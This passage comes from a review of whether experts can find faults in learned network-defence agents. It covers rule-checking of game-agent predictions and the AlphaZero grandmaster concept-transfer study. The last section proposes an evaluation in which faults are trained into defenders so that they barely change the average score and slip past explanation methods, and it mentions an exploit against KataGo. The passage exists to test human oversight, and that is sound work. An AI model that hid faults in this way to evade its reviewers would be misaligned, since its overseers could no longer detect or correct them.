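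*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing whether people can find unknown faults. The agent in this study plays a strategy game by predicting what will happen after each possible move. Users write rules that the predictions should obey, and software finds every violation. One such rule is that a base can lose health but never regain it. In one game that the agent lost, its developers found that 26,540 of 103,520 predictions had the opponent's base regaining health. The agent won 80 to 90 per cent of its games against other agents, so its win rate had not revealed the fault.

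Seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning then tried the system. After a 30-minute tutorial, they had the rest of a two-hour session to write rules. They wrote 126, of which 98 were correct and 12 described things that are usually but not always true. The other 16 rested on mistaken assumptions about the game, so any violation of them would have been a false alarm. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many faults the students would have found by watching replays.

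Security experts could write rules like these without understanding a neural network. An analyst might require that the predicted chance of losing the payroll server never falls just because another machine has been compromised. But the method works only if the defender makes predictions people can read, as Hammar and colleagues' rollout defender does. A policy network trained with PPO doesn't produce such predictions.

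### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The strongest evidence that experts can learn from self-play comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became far better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero's neural network that were missing from human play, then tried to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

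AlphaZero examines many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it had rejected, and recorded the neural network's internal activity at each step as a list of numbers, *z*. They then searched for a set of weights, *v*, that satisfied

$$v\cdot z_t^{\text{preferred}}\;\ge\;v\cdot z_t^{\text{rejected}}$$

at every step *t*, favouring sets in which most of the weights were zero. The result is a candidate concept, something that was present more strongly in the good plan than in the bad ones. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

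A candidate may be useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers applied two filters:

1. **Can another program learn it?** They found other positions that fitted the same concept and used them to train a program that did not know it. They kept the concept only if the examples helped that program to play such positions.
2. **Is it new?** They compared the concept with patterns in AlphaZero's games and in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in the human ones.

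The researchers turned the surviving concepts into puzzles. In one position, most strong players would use a rook to continue their attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king and gives the opponent time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps the advantage.

After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters were better at finding the moves it would choose. Their comments also suggested that they understood its plans. The study had only four players and no untaught group for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from practice, or from realising that the puzzles rewarded unexpected moves. Schut and colleagues say only that the results "suggest" an improvement.

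Even so, the study is encouraging for people who want to learn from replays, because the grandmasters learned from well-chosen examples without a written explanation or a decision tree. But the researchers counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, so the grandmasters were learning to agree with it, while a reviewer has to notice when the program is wrong. Someone who had learned to play exactly like KataGo would presumably have fallen for the same ring trick.

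Chess also has several advantages over network defence. Both chess players see the whole board, so a puzzle can have one best move. A network defender sees only alerts and may need to randomise, in which case the answer to a puzzle would be a probability. The chessboard and rules stay the same, while an organisation keeps adding machines and changing software, so a lesson learned on one network may not apply to another. Chess players also have centuries of recorded theory, ratings that measure their skill, and computer programs that can judge a disputed move. Network defenders have no comparable way to settle whether isolating a server was the best response.

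Finally, the grandmasters were learning from a player better than themselves. In Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues' tests, however, people did far better than the learned defenders, so a security expert reviewing one of those defenders would have had more faults to find than ideas to learn.

### A study with planted faults

Researchers could test the reviewers directly by giving them learned defenders with known faults. For example:

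| Planted fault | Why a reviewer might miss it |
|---|---|
| The defender ignores alerts from one server | The fault matters only when an attacker goes there |
| It isolates the file server whenever the nightly backup starts | This looks like a response to unusual traffic |
| It protects the database server on 90 per cent of nights instead of 75 | No single night looks wrong |
| It restores a machine when a cheaper action would do | The attacker still loses access |

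The researchers would have to train these faults into the neural network, for instance by hiding one server's alerts during training. It would be easier to add a separate program that overrides the network's choices, but an explanation method that examines only the network could not detect such a fault. The researchers should also choose faults that barely change the average score, since otherwise the experts could detect them from the score alone.

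Half the defenders should have no planted fault, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every defender would get a perfect result. Reviewers should also have to describe the situation that triggers a fault, because someone who guesses whether a defender is faulty will be right half the time. Learned defenders will have some faults that nobody planted, so the researchers should replay every reported case in the simulator and count it as a false alarm only if the fault doesn't appear. Some of the sound defenders should randomise their choices, to show how often reviewers mistake a correct but unlucky choice for a fault.

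Working analysts would review the defenders with different aids, such as command logs alone, replays, replays with importance scores, an extracted decision tree, or written reports. Each analyst would use several aids but never see the same defender twice. One aid should consist of fake explanations, which are fluent but taken from a different defender. If analysts find as many faults in the defenders using the fake explanations as they do using the real ones, the content of the real ones isn't helping.

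The study would mainly measure how many faults reviewers find, how many false alarms they raise and how long they take. The researchers should ask about trust separately. To test whether the strategy is interpretable, they should also ask reviewers to predict the defender's action, or the probability of each action, in new situations. The study needs two versions because incident handlers and auditors work under very different conditions. Incident handlers would have about three minutes per decision, and auditors would have an hour or more per defender.

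The study would need more people than most of the studies described here. Suppose reviewers find 40 per cent of the faults with logs alone, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement to 60 per cent. They would need about 97 judgements of faulty defenders for each aid. If each analyst reviewed four faulty defenders with each aid, the study would need about 25 analysts, and probably more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. With two aids and an equal number of sound defenders, each analyst would review 16 defenders, which would take two days at an hour each. Comparing five aids would take each analyst a week, so it would be sensible to start with two.

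The researchers should also train new attackers against the same defenders and record which faults the attackers exploit. An attacker might find the ignored server faster than any analyst. It would probably miss the backup fault, which occurs without an attack, but an analyst who knows when the backups run might recognise it at once.
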